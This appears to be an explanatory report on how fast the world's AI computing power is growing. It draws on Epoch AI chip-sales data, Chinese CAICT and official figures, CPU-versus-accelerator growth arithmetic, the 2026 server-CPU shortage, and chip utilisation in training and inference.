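Growth in computing power is easily mistaken for growth in the number of chips. Computing power has been doubling roughly every nine months, but the number of chips has grown more slowly. In Epoch AI's data, the computing power sold per quarter rose 4.2-fold between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The number of chips sold rose only from about 1.7 million to 2.7 million, and the average chip sold became 2.7 times as powerful. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, reported in August 2026 that the world had about 20 million AI chips and that this number would double roughly every nine months, which is about the rate for computing power.

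### Chips sold, running and retired

A chip adds no computing power until it is installed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, said in May 2025 that its hardware began earning income about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut this delay to weeks. The full delay between the recorded sale of a chip and its use can be longer, because NVIDIA may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, before any data centre has received them.

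Epoch AI therefore estimates that, of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter and 12 million if it is two. The gap is wide because recent sales make up a large share of a fast-growing stock. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, chips sold in the latest three months make up about 21% of the total, and chips sold in the latest six months about 38%. With the same delays, about 26 million or 20 million of the 33 million H100e sold by mid-2026 would be running.

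A constant delay lowers the level of the running stock but not its long-run growth rate, because the running stock follows the sold stock a few months later. A changing delay does affect growth. If data centres cut the time they take to install chips from two quarters to one, the running stock would grow faster than the sold stock for a while. Shortages of buildings or electricity could have the opposite effect.

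Chip retirements have had little effect on the stock so far. If every chip lasted only three years, the low end of the likely range, all the chips sold in 2022 would have been retired by the end of 2025, but they provided only about 1% of the total computing power. Even if all those sold in 2023 had been retired too, the total would be less than 8% lower, and the stock would have grown 2.8-fold in 2025 instead of 3.1-fold.

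Owners also have good reason to keep old chips running. Dylan Patel, head of SemiAnalysis, which produced the Huawei figures, argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that an H100 is worth more now than it was three years ago. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year, which suggests strong demand for existing chips.

### Chips left out of the count

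You and colleagues count only the main AI chips of five companies. They leave out gaming GPUs, chips for self-driving cars, and the accelerators that Meta designs with Broadcom, and they treat sales of the L40 as zero. Meta spent about $1 billion with Broadcom in 2024, compared with NVIDIA's revenue of about $100 billion, but custom chips usually deliver more computing power per dollar. Trainium2, for example, has about two-thirds of an H100's rated speed and costs Amazon about $4,000, compared with more than $20,000 for an H100.

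Epoch AI thinks the five companies it covers account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. If so, leaving out other companies' chips lowers the estimated total somewhat but has little effect on its growth rate, unless sales of those chips are growing at a very different rate. This could happen if more large technology companies start to use accelerators they design themselves.

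### Counting machines instead of sales

Another way to measure AI hardware is to survey AI supercomputers, which are systems of many AI chips working together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on more than 500 of these systems from 2019 to 2025. The largest now have more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars. The 16-bit performance of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips in a leading system and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, and multiplying the two gives the overall growth of about 2.5-fold.

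The electrical power needs of leading systems doubled every 13 months, according to Epoch AI's summary. They grew more slowly than performance because newer chips do more arithmetic per unit of energy.

The dataset of individual machines covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, so it cannot be used to measure the stock. The 3.3-fold growth rate comes instead from chip sales, which cover most of the market. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a news brief, mistakenly applies the 10% to 20% coverage to that rate and concludes that the world's computing power must be much larger than Epoch AI's numbers show.

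The nine-month doubling time that Pilz and colleagues found matches the one for new compute since 2024, but does not confirm it, because their figure describes the largest machines since 2019 rather than the whole market over a shorter, later period. Machines that companies announce publicly may also differ from those they don't disclose.

The largest single sites have grown even faster. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, finds that the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That month, the largest was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100e. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis passed it in September with 100,000 and doubled in size by February 2025. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, reached 300,000 in June 2025. By November 2026, the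 largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with about 1.5 million.

This trend could easily change, because it covers little more than two years and each new record depends on one company's plans. According to Epoch AI, Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. If that were the next record, growth from November 2026 would be about 2.2-fold a year, or a doubling every 11 months.

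The computing power of the largest site can also grow while the world total does not, if companies put more of their chips in one place. Colossus 1 had about 2% of all the accelerator computing power sold by the end of September 2024, and Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100e is about 4.5% of the stock implied for mid-2026. Much of the growth at the largest site therefore came from concentration, in addition to growth in the stock.

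## What happens to the growth rate when CPUs are added?

Adding CPUs lowers the growth rate because their computing power grows much more slowly than that of accelerators. The size of the drop depends mainly on the CPUs' share of the total, which varies greatly with the number format and the machines included. Depending on these choices, estimated growth for the same year can range from just over a third to more than a doubling.

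The growth factor of a total is the average of the growth factors of its parts, weighted by each part's share at the start of the year. Suppose accelerators start the year with 40 units of computing power and CPUs with 60. If accelerators grow 2.5-fold and CPUs 1.2-fold, they end the year with 100 and 72. The total has gone from 100 to 172, a factor of 1.72, which is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1.2. In general:

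total growth factor = s × a + (1 − s) × c

Here s is the accelerators' share of the starting total, a is their growth factor and c is the growth factor of CPUs. Setting the result equal to 2 and solving for s gives the share that accelerators need for the total to double:

s = (2 − c) ÷ (a − c)

Epoch AI's rate for new accelerator compute since 2024 gives a = 2.5. If we assume c = 1.2, the threshold is 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or about 62%. The table shows the threshold for other rates.

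| Accelerators' growth factor | Threshold if CPUs grow 1.1-fold | If CPUs grow 1.2-fold | If CPUs grow 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 82% | 80% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 64% | 62% | 55% |
| 3.1 | 45% | 42% | 35% |

The accelerators' growth rate affects the combined rate much more than the CPUs' does. The combined rate is a weighted average of the two, so total computing power cannot double in a year when neither accelerator nor CPU computing power does.

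If accelerator computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and CPU computing power by a factor of 1.2, the ratio of accelerator to CPU computing power roughly doubles each year, so the accelerators' share of the total keeps rising. Accelerators that start with 20% of the total would pass the 62% threshold after about two and a half years, and the total would then more than double every year for as long as both rates held.

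The rule works for either new compute or the compute stock, as long as the shares and growth factors all refer to the same one. The figures below are for the stock.

### A count of the world's servers

The closest thing to a current combined count is in *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), a "blue book" on computing power from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. The book, which appears to be the latest edition, puts the world's total at 1,397 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) in 2023, up 54% from 2022. General-purpose servers supplied 497 exaFLOP/s, AI servers 875 and supercomputers 25.

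For both kinds of server, CAICT multiplies the number shipped each year by the average speed of that year's servers, then adds up the results for the last six years. It uses six years because that is the usual service life of a server, according to its earlier *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021). Data on supercomputers come mainly from the TOP500, a public ranking of the world's fastest machines.

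A general-purpose server's speed is a rated maximum:

processors × cores per processor × clock cycles per second × 32-bit operations per cycle

A hypothetical server with ordinary specifications has two 32-core processors running at 2.5 billion cycles per second, with each core completing 32 operations per cycle. Its rating is 2 × 32 × 2.5 billion × 32, or about 5.1 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing CAICT's total for China by the number of servers it covers gives an average of 6.4 trillion. At that speed, the world's 497 exaFLOP/s would take about 78 million servers, or 13 million for each of the six years. CAICT puts world shipments at 12 million in 2023, so the count is at least internally consistent.

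CAICT rates AI servers at 16 bits and supercomputers at 64, then converts both to 32 bits without giving the conversion factors. For AI servers, it seems to roughly halve the 16-bit rating. At half the larger H100's dense 16-bit rating, about 495 trillion FLOP/s, Epoch AI's 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 would total about 790 exaFLOP/s, close to CAICT's 875. At the same chip's speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about 67 trillion FLOP/s without the Tensor Cores, they would total only 107 exaFLOP/s. CAICT and Epoch AI count somewhat different chips, but that could hardly explain an eightfold gap.

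The count leaves out personal computers, phones and other end-user devices. CAICT chose to concentrate on computing power that comes in large, dense installations.

| | World, 2020 (exaFLOP/s) | World, 2023 (exaFLOP/s) | World growth factor per year | China, 2023 (exaFLOP/s) | China, growth in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose servers | 313 | 497 | 1.17 | 140 | 17% |
| AI servers or chips | 107 | 875 | 2.0 | 289 | 62% |
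| Supercomputers | 9 | 25 | 1.4 | 5 | over 30% |
| Total | 429 | 1,397 | 1.48 | 435 | 44% |

The AI growth factor is the least reliable of these because the 2021 edition counted accelerator chips and the newer one counts AI servers. In 2023, China had 31% of the world total and the United States had 41%.

In the Chinese column, AI servers made up about 59% of the total at the start of 2023. Weighting the two growth factors by share gives 0.59 × 1.62 + 0.41 × 1.17 = 1.44, which matches the 44% growth that CAICT reports. Growth in the world total has sped up for the same reason as in Hilbert and López's older series. The total grew by 39% in 2020 and by 54% in 2023. AI chips made up a quarter of it at the end of 2020, and AI servers made up 63% at the end of 2023.

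On these figures, the world total fell well short of doubling in 2023, and it could not have doubled because AI computing power itself grew only about 1.9-fold. Epoch AI's 5.6-fold growth for that year is too high because its database leaves out chips sold before 2022. It includes only about 140 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2022, compared with about 450 in CAICT's six-year window at the same rating. Adding Epoch AI's 2023 sales to CAICT's starting stock gives growth of about 2.4-fold for AI hardware and 1.8-fold for the total. The total then grows faster than CAICT's 54% but still does not double, because CPUs and supercomputers made up half of the starting total.

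CAICT forecasts growth of more than 50% a year for five years, again short of doubling each year, and a total above 16,000 exaFLOP/s in 2030, with over 90% of it in AI servers. That forecast already looks much too low, because Epoch AI's 21 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 amount to about 10,000 exaFLOP/s at the Tensor Cores' 32-bit rating, without counting any CPUs. CAICT's 2021 edition had forecast 3,300 exaFLOP/s for all hardware by 2025.

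### How fast CPU computing power grows

CAICT's world figures for general-purpose servers imply growth of 17% a year from 2020 to 2023, close to the factor of 1.2 a year assumed above. Most of this growth comes from faster servers, since shipments have not been rising much.

World server shipments fell by 21% in 2023, to 11.97 million, according to figures from the market research firm IDC that CAICT cites. Revenue still rose by 12%, so the average price went up by 42%. The market total may well include AI servers, which cost far more than ordinary ones. A few more of those would raise the average price without any change in CPUs, so the price rise does not show that CPUs got faster.

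The Chinese data separate general-purpose servers from AI servers. Shipments of general-purpose servers in China rose by only 1.1% in 2023, to 3.89 million, and averaged 3.65 million a year over the six years. When shipments are this steady, the computing power of a six-year stock grows at about the same rate as the speed of a new server. The stock's 17% growth therefore suggests that each year's servers were roughly 15% faster than the last. China's AI servers averaged about 254 trillion FLOP/s each in CAICT's converted 32-bit figures, 40 times the average for general-purpose servers.

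More recent figures for China also show general-purpose computing power growing more slowly than AI computing power. The journalist Gu reported in February 2025 that IDC and the Chinese server manufacturer Inspur estimated 2024 growth at 20.6% for general-purpose computing power and 74.1% for AI computing power. For 2023 to 2028, IDC (2025) forecast average annual growth of 18.8% for general-purpose computing and 46.2% for AI, up from 16.6% and 33.9% in its previous forecasts.

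A growth factor of about 1.2 for CPUs is therefore reasonable. However, the evidence after 2023 comes from one country, and rising demand for CPUs from AI agents may have raised the rate since then. Replacing 1.2 with CAICT's 1.17 or IDC's 1.206 changes the 62% threshold by less than one percentage point, while a factor of 1.4 would lower it to 55%.

By IDC's estimates, China's combined computing power did not double in 2024. Its growth rate is a weighted average of 74.1% and 20.6%, so it must lie between them whatever the shares are.

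### How the number format changes the shares

*Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, from The Chip Letter, uses a rough calculation to show how much depends on the format. It compares the H100s that NVIDIA expected to ship in 2023 with the hardware already in the public cloud, the data centres where companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power.

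At 64 bits, the new chips look fairly modest. NVIDIA expected to ship 550,000 H100s. The Chip Letter assumed that they were all the H100 PCIe, a slower version that does 26 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives about 14 exaFLOP/s. For the existing cloud it guessed 30 million servers at half a trillion FLOP/s each, or 15 exaFLOP/s, plus at most 10 from older GPUs. The new H100s would then add about 57% to a base of 25. (They would also have more than twice the computing power of all 500 machines on the TOP500 list, which together managed 5.2 exaFLOP/s in June 2023.)

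The Chip Letter then switched to the H100's 32-bit Tensor Core rating of 756 trillion operations per second, which raises the new chips' total to about 400 exaFLOP/s. It assumed that the existing hardware's speed would only double, to under 50 exaFLOP/s, so the new H100s would have about eight times the computing power of the existing hardware.

That ratio is too high. The PCIe card's 756 trillion is almost certainly one of NVIDIA's doubled ratings, which apply only when the chip can skip zeros. The larger H100 is faster than the PCIe card, yet its dense 32-bit rating is only about 495 trillion. The PCIe card's dense rating would be 378 trillion, which lowers the new compute to 208 exaFLOP/s and the ratio to about four.

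The older GPUs should also be rated by their Tensor Core speed, because Tensor Cores provide most of their 32-bit computing power and doubling their 64-bit speed understates it. The A100 does a little under 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, but its Tensor Cores do about 156 trillion dense 32-bit operations per second. If the older GPUs were all A100s, The Chip Letter's upper limit of 10 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits would equal about a million chips, which would provide around 156 exaFLOP/s at 32 bits.

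| Rating | Existing cloud (exaFLOP/s) | New H100s (exaFLOP/s) | New relative to existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 25 | 14 | 0.57 |
| 32-bit Tensor Core, as The Chip Letter has it | 50 | 416 | 8.3 |
| The same, with the H100s at their dense rating | 50 | 208 | 4.2 |
| The same, with older GPUs also on their Tensor Cores | 186 | 208 | 1.1 |

With the corrected figures, the new H100s still slightly more than double the total at 32 bits, but a higher CPU estimate could easily bring the increase below a doubling. The Chip Letter called its figure of 30 million servers "a wild guess really". The speed assumed for each server, half a trillion 64-bit operations per second, is about one trillion at 32 bits, while CAICT's 2021 white paper put a mainstream two-processor server at four trillion. At that speed, the cloud's CPUs would supply 120 exaFLOP/s instead of 30, and the new H100s would add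 only about 75% to the total.

One of the Chip Letter's readers wondered whether its base of 25 was too small, because China's industry ministry had just claimed 197 exaFLOP/s for China alone. Much of the difference comes from how the two define computing power. The Chip Letter left out private data centres and counted 64-bit operations, while the ministry appears to have counted 32-bit ones.

### Why the Chinese figures seem to clash

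China's official figures for AI computing power are hard to use without knowing which number format they assume. The industry ministry put the country's total computing power at 280 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2024, including 90 exaFLOP/s of AI computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). IDC and Inspur estimated AI computing for the same year at 725.3 exaFLOP/s, about eight times as much.

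The ministry's figure is probably in 32-bit operations, since CAICT's blue book gives that format for the ministry's total a year earlier. The larger figures are from a 16-bit series. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2025), a report on the economics of computing power, puts AI computing at 748 exaFLOP/s at the end of March 2025 and labels this number as 16-bit. IDC's figure of 725 exaFLOP/s for 2024 is slightly lower, which is consistent with the same series.

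Halving the 16-bit figure would leave about 360 exaFLOP/s, four times the ministry's 90. But if the ministry rates accelerators on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the drop is about 15-fold for an H100 and could plausibly average eightfold across a mix of older and Chinese chips, which would bring the total to about 90.

Differences in scope may also explain some of the gap between 90 and 725. For 2023, the ministry's total was 230 exaFLOP/s and CAICT's was 435, although both were in 32-bit operations. The ministry counted computing infrastructure, such as data centres, whereas CAICT counted equipment shipped over six years. The number format probably explains most of the gap, but the exact share can't be calculated without the ministry's conversion factors.

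Official publications have mixed the two series. The Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) gives 788 exaFLOP/s of AI computing for June 2025 and describes this as a significant increase from 90 at the end of 2024. That would be almost ninefold growth in six months, yet the same article has China's total growing by about 30% a year. The website of the Digital China Summit (2025) reported that the 748 exaFLOP/s of early 2025 made up 35% of China's total, which would put the total at over 2,100 exaFLOP/s, more than seven times the ministry's figure from three months before. The 35% makes more sense as a share within the 32-bit series. A government plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had set the same share as a target for 2025, along with a total of over 300 exaFLOP/s.

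In the 32-bit series, China's total grew by about 22% in 2024, from 230 to 280 exaFLOP/s, which is far short of doubling. AI computing made up only about a third of the total even at the end of the year.

The latest official figure is much higher, at 1,590 exaFLOP/s of AI computing at the end of 2025. It comes from the National Data Administration and appears in *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an article republished by China's trade promotion council, CCPIT. The number format isn't given, but the figure's size fits the 16-bit series. It is 53% above the 1,037 exaFLOP/s that IDC had forecast for 2025 and 2.2 times IDC's estimate for 2024.

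If that growth is real, China's AI computing power more than doubled in 2025. But the official figure grew at an odd pace, rising only 5% between March and June, from 748 to 788, and then doubling in the next six months. Many new data centres could explain the doubling, but so could a wider survey or a change of method.

Even if China's AI computing power had grown 2.2-fold, the country's combined total would not clearly have doubled. With CPUs growing 1.2-fold, AI hardware would have needed to make up 80% of the starting total for it to double. IDC's figure of 725 exaFLOP/s for AI hardware and the ministry's 190 exaFLOP/s for everything else give AI hardware a 79% share. This overstates its share, because AI chips are rated at 16-bit precision and the rest at 32-bit.

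### When the combined total doubles

Combining Epoch AI's accelerator stock with CAICT's server count gives a workable estimate for the whole world. The stock of accelerators was equivalent to about 12.6 million H100s in mid-2025 and grew 2.6-fold over the following year. If general-purpose servers have kept growing by 17% a year since 2023, their total computing power was about 630 exaFLOP/s in mid-2025.

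At the Tensor Cores' dense 32-bit rating, the accelerators had about 6,200 exaFLOP/s, or 91% of the combined total for CPUs and accelerators. On this measure, the total grew about 2.5-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every nine months, which is only slightly slower than accelerators alone.

Moving to 8 bits would not bring the growth rate down. If CPUs, like accelerators, double their speed each time the number of bits halves, each keeps the same share of the total. If CPUs gain less, accelerators make up even more of the total.

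On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the accelerators had about 840 exaFLOP/s, or 57% of the total, and the combined growth factor is almost exactly 2.0. The true factor is probably lower, because this calculation treats every H100-equivalent as an H100, and much of newer accelerators' higher 8-bit rating comes from circuits that don't speed up ordinary arithmetic. The problem is worse at 64 bits, which many AI chips barely support.

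Personal computers and phones could change the result, but mostly through their graphics chips. CAICT estimated in 2021 that two million mainstream notebooks had a combined one exaFLOP/s, so a billion of them would add about 500 exaFLOP/s, somewhat less than the world's servers. At the Tensor Core rating, it would take nearly eight billion such notebooks to bring the combined growth factor below 2.

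Graphics chips matter more. AI Impacts estimated their total computing power in early 2023 at about 4,000 exaFLOP/s at 32 bits, with a range from 1,400 to 7,800. This seems to include the graphics circuits in consumer devices. Nobody has a good growth rate for these chips. The table uses an assumed rate of 20% a year, which would bring the total to about 6,000 exaFLOP/s by mid-2025, and does not correct for a small overlap with the data-centre GPUs in Epoch AI's count.

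| What the total includes | Growth factor, accelerators at Tensor Core rating | Growth factor, all on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators alone | 2.6 | 2.6 at most |
| Accelerators and general-purpose servers | 2.5 | 2.0 at most |
| The same, plus consumer graphics chips | 1.9 (1.7 to 2.2) | 1.4 (1.3 to 1.5) |

The ranges in the bottom row reflect only AI Impacts' uncertainty about the size of the graphics stock. The left-hand figure in that row is also biased towards accelerators, because the estimate leaves out the Tensor Cores in many consumer graphics chips.

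With consumer graphics included, the total therefore probably did not double in the year to mid-2026, even at the Tensor Core rating. On the same assumptions, accelerators' share of this wider total rose from just under half in mid-2025 to about two-thirds in mid-2026. If accelerators grow 2.5-fold again, the total will therefore grow about 2.1-fold in the year to mid-2027. On ordinary arithmetic, accelerators would have made up at most about a fifth of the total in mid-2026, and the total would grow about 1.5-fold over the following year.

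## How much of the combined computing power can AI systems use?

Adding the FLOP/s of CPUs and accelerators makes sense for AI only if operations on one can replace operations on the other, and mostly they can't. Accelerators run the models, CPUs run almost everything around the models, and a shortage of either can limit the use of the other. Accelerators also reach only about 40% of their rated speed in training, and often closer to 10% when generating text. At 40% of rated speed, the 20 to 26 million H100e running in mid-2026 could do the arithmetic of 8 to 10 million H100s running at full rated speed.

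### Can one kind of chip replace the other?

A CPU can run a neural network, but slowly. The ordinary two-processor server in the earlier example does about 5.1 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and an H100's Tensor Cores do about 495 trillion, so 97 such servers count as much as one H100 in a simple sum. In principle, the 97 servers could run the same model, but they would have to split it up and pass intermediate results over a network, which takes much longer than moving data within one chip.

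Accelerators can replace CPUs even less well than CPUs can replace accelerators. When a CPU opens files, compiles a program or searches text, it does few floating-point operations, and each step often depends on the result of the last. A TPU cannot do this work at all, and a GPU does it badly. FLOP/s is therefore a poor measure of what CPUs contribute to AI, because much of that contribution isn't floating-point arithmetic.

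Consumer graphics chips made up about half of the widest total in mid-2025. Their circuits are suited to AI, and they can run small models for their owners. Training a large model on chips spread across millions of homes is much harder, because a one-gigabit home connection carries 0.125 gigabytes per second, while an H100 in a data centre typically has a network link that carries 50 gigabytes per second.

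A bottleneck model is an alternative to adding CPU and accelerator computing power together. Each sets its own limit on output, and output equals the lower limit. AI agents are a good example because they switch between the two kinds of chip. An accelerator runs the AI model, which selects an action such as testing a piece of code. A CPU runs the test and returns the result to the AI model, which selects the next action.

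Suppose each of an agent's steps takes three seconds of model time and one second of CPU time, or four seconds in total. The three seconds are invented, but one second is the median delay for tool calls in a benchmark that NVIDIA describes. If accelerators become twice as fast, each step takes 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 seconds, so the agent becomes only 1.6 times as fast. The CPU's share of the time rises from 25% to 40%. Even an infinitely fast accelerator would make the agent only four times as fast as it was originally.

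A data centre can avoid some of the waiting by running many agents at once, so that an accelerator serves one agent while another waits for its tool. Suppose it has enough accelerators for 300 model calls at a time and enough CPUs for 100 tool calls at a time. Each kind of chip can then support 100 steps per second.

| | Accelerators can support | CPUs can support | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
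| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accelerators grow 2.5-fold | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| Accelerators grow 2.5-fold, CPUs 1.2-fold | 250 | 120 | 120 |
| The same growth, but CPUs could support 250 at the start | 250 | 300 | 250 |

In the third row, output rises by only 20%, whereas total FLOP/s would rise 2.4-fold if accelerators started with 91% of it, their share of the accelerator-and-server count in mid-2025. In the last row, CPUs start with spare capacity, so output grows as fast as the accelerators do.

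Real data centres fall somewhere between the two models. Operators can respond to a CPU shortage by buying more CPUs, moving some from other work, or giving agents tasks that need fewer tool calls. The strict bottleneck model therefore overestimates how long a shortage would hold AI back, while the sum doesn't account for shortages.

### What CPUs do in AI work

Before training, CPUs clean the text and images and convert them into the numbers the model takes in. During training, they supply the accelerators with data. They also run the simulated environments for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries a task and gets a score. If the task is to write a program, for instance, a CPU has to run the program and its tests before the training software can score the attempt.

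CPUs do similar work for finished agents. Tom's Hardware's *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* describes a coding agent with tools that read, write and edit files, search code, and run build and test commands. Each tool is an ordinary Python function, and the model only selects which function to call and its input.

Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), from Georgia Tech and Intel, examined such agents on two machines in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and an NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000, a workstation GPU. The other had a 72-core NVIDIA CPU and an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. According to *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026), a follow-up on which CPU features affect an agent's speed, the researchers found that running tools took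 a significant part of the total time.

The share of time spent on the CPU varies too much between agents for a single percentage to describe them all. An agent that calls a small, fast model and then compiles a large program will spend most of its time on the CPU, while one that reasons at length before looking up a fact will spend very little there. Tom's Hardware says the field still lacks reliable, repeatable benchmarks for the CPU's share of the work. The publication is building one that measures how many agent sessions a CPU can run while keeping each one responsive.

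### The server-CPU shortage of 2026

The market gives clearer evidence that CPUs and accelerators are complements. CPUs ran short as large numbers of new accelerators came onto the market. If one could replace the other, the new accelerators would have reduced demand for CPUs.

Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026) reported in May that delivery times for server CPUs, normally one to two weeks, had grown to eight to twelve weeks for AMD's and up to six months for some of Intel's, and that prices had risen by as much as 20% since March. Sims, in *It's not just memory anymore*, cites a similar Nikkei Asia report that one server manufacturer's wait had grown from two weeks to several months. Hsiao (2026), in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity*, reported that by July Chinese cloud companies were under pressure to sign long-term supply commitments. According to an investors'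 news item, *AMD vs. Intel* (2026), Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company could meet only about half of its customers' demand, but this is a weak source for such a striking figure.

Intel's data-centre and AI revenue also rose, up 22% from a year before to $5.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tech Times. AMD's data-centre revenue rose 57% to $5.8 billion, but that includes its accelerators. For server CPUs alone, AMD's Lisa Su said that sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each grown by more than 50%.

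Executives at Intel and AMD attribute the demand to AI. At an investor conference earlier in the year, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said "the CPU has become cool again this year" and pointed to agents, while AMD's Su credited growing use of AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘CPUs are cool again,' Intel and AMD reporting spikes in CPU demand*. Both companies have an interest in this explanation because they sell CPUs. Supply also played a part, since Sims notes that AMD has to compete with other chip designers for manufacturing capacity. Still, delivery times and prices are harder to exaggerate than forecasts, and they also suggest strong demand.

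Tan also told investors that data centres had gone from about one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and were heading towards one for one. *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a range of one CPU for every four to eight GPUs when chatbots were the main use. These figures are rough. NVIDIA's GB200 systems already have one CPU for every two GPUs, and a ratio of chip counts doesn't account for how powerful each chip is.

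Even so, a rough calculation shows why such a shift would strain supply. About 2.7 million AI chips were sold in the third quarter of 2025. Manufacturers shipped about 12 million servers worldwide in 2023, or 3 million a quarter. If each server had two CPUs, that would be 6 million CPUs a quarter.

| CPUs per accelerator | CPUs needed per quarter | Share of all server CPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every 8 | 0.34 million | 6% |
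| 1 for every 4 | 0.68 million | 11% |
| 1 for every 1 | 2.7 million | 45% |

AI data centres bought only a small share of CPUs at the old ratio of CPUs to accelerators, but with one CPU per accelerator they would need nearly half of all the CPUs the industry was shipping.

AMD has raised its forecast for growth in the CPU market from about 18% to 35% a year, according to Stokel-Walker. Market growth includes price rises, so computing power may grow more slowly. Suppose accelerators start at 91% of the total and grow 2.6-fold a year. Even if CPU computing power then grew 1.35-fold a year instead of 1.17-fold, the combined growth factor would rise only from 2.47 to 2.49. The combined figure would therefore barely change when a CPU shortage began or ended, even if the shortage delayed whole data centres.

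CPUs and accelerators also draw on the same electricity. Anthony (2026) reports in *Business development in the agentic AI era puts CPUs first* that limits on data-centre power are shaping how companies design servers and when they replace them. Where power is the limit, adding CPUs leaves less power for accelerators, so operators have to find the right mix and cannot buy more of both.

### Why accelerators fall short in training

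Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the usual measure of how well a training run uses its chips. It is the arithmetic the model strictly needs, divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done in the same time at their rated speed. Well-tuned training runs typically reach 35% to 50%, and less careful ones may reach only 10% to 20%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, claims more than 50% on NVIDIA's Hopper chips and says public benchmarks usually show 35% to 45%.

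Chips spend the rest of the time waiting, for several reasons. Some steps between the matrix multiplications do little arithmetic for each number they fetch, so memory speed limits how fast they run. Chips that share a model must also exchange results, so the faster chips have to wait for the slowest.

The percentages also depend on the number format. Meta trained with 16-bit numbers, and its percentages compare the speed it achieved with the H100's 16-bit rating. That speed is only about 20% of the 8-bit rating used to define the H100-equivalent.

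Low utilisation reduces the amount of usable compute, but does not change its growth rate unless utilisation itself changes. If every training run reached 40% of rated speed this year and next, usable compute for training would grow as fast as rated compute. A rise in utilisation from 35% to 50% would give a one-time increase of 43% in usable compute. Because utilisation cannot exceed 100%, improving it cannot keep adding to growth for many years.

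### Why they fall further short when generating text

Running a trained model is called inference. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues at the cloud company DigitalOcean explain that, for each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far. Chips with faster memory therefore produce tokens faster.

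A model with 70 billion weights stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data, as 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token requires two operations per weight, and at the H100's 8-bit rating, those 140 billion operations take 0.07 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

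Operators reduce this problem by batching, which means reading the weights once and using them for many conversations. With 100 conversations, the arithmetic takes 7 milliseconds, a third of the reading time, and with about 300 the two times would be equal. But the H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights leave 10 for the caches of all the conversations. Batching also doesn't reduce the reading of those caches, since each conversation mostly has its own. Both problems get worse in long conversations because their caches are larger.

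According to a calculation from 2023 cloud prices, A100s ran at about 10% of their theoretical maximum speed when generating text, compared with about 33% when training models. Software has improved since then, but the large gap between the two results from the way models generate text.

The H200 shows how much memory matters. It has the same processor and rated speed as the H100, so the two chips count the same in H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, 1.4 times the H100's. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Faster memory alone would explain a gain of about 1.4 times. The rest probably comes from the extra space, because in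 the example above an H200 would have 71 gigabytes left for caches instead of 10.

### Communication between chips

Models too big for one chip have to be split across several, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. An H100 reads its own memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second. According to SemiAnalysis, its links to the other GPUs in the same eight-GPU machine carry 450 gigabytes per second, and its network connection to other machines carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. The links within the machine are therefore about seven times slower than the chip's memory, and the network is nine times slower than those links.

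This makes it inefficient to split a model across machines. Wing calculates that Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 GB of memory with 16-bit numbers. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, so the operator must either use fewer bits per weight or spread the model over more machines. Eight H200s have enough memory to hold the whole model.

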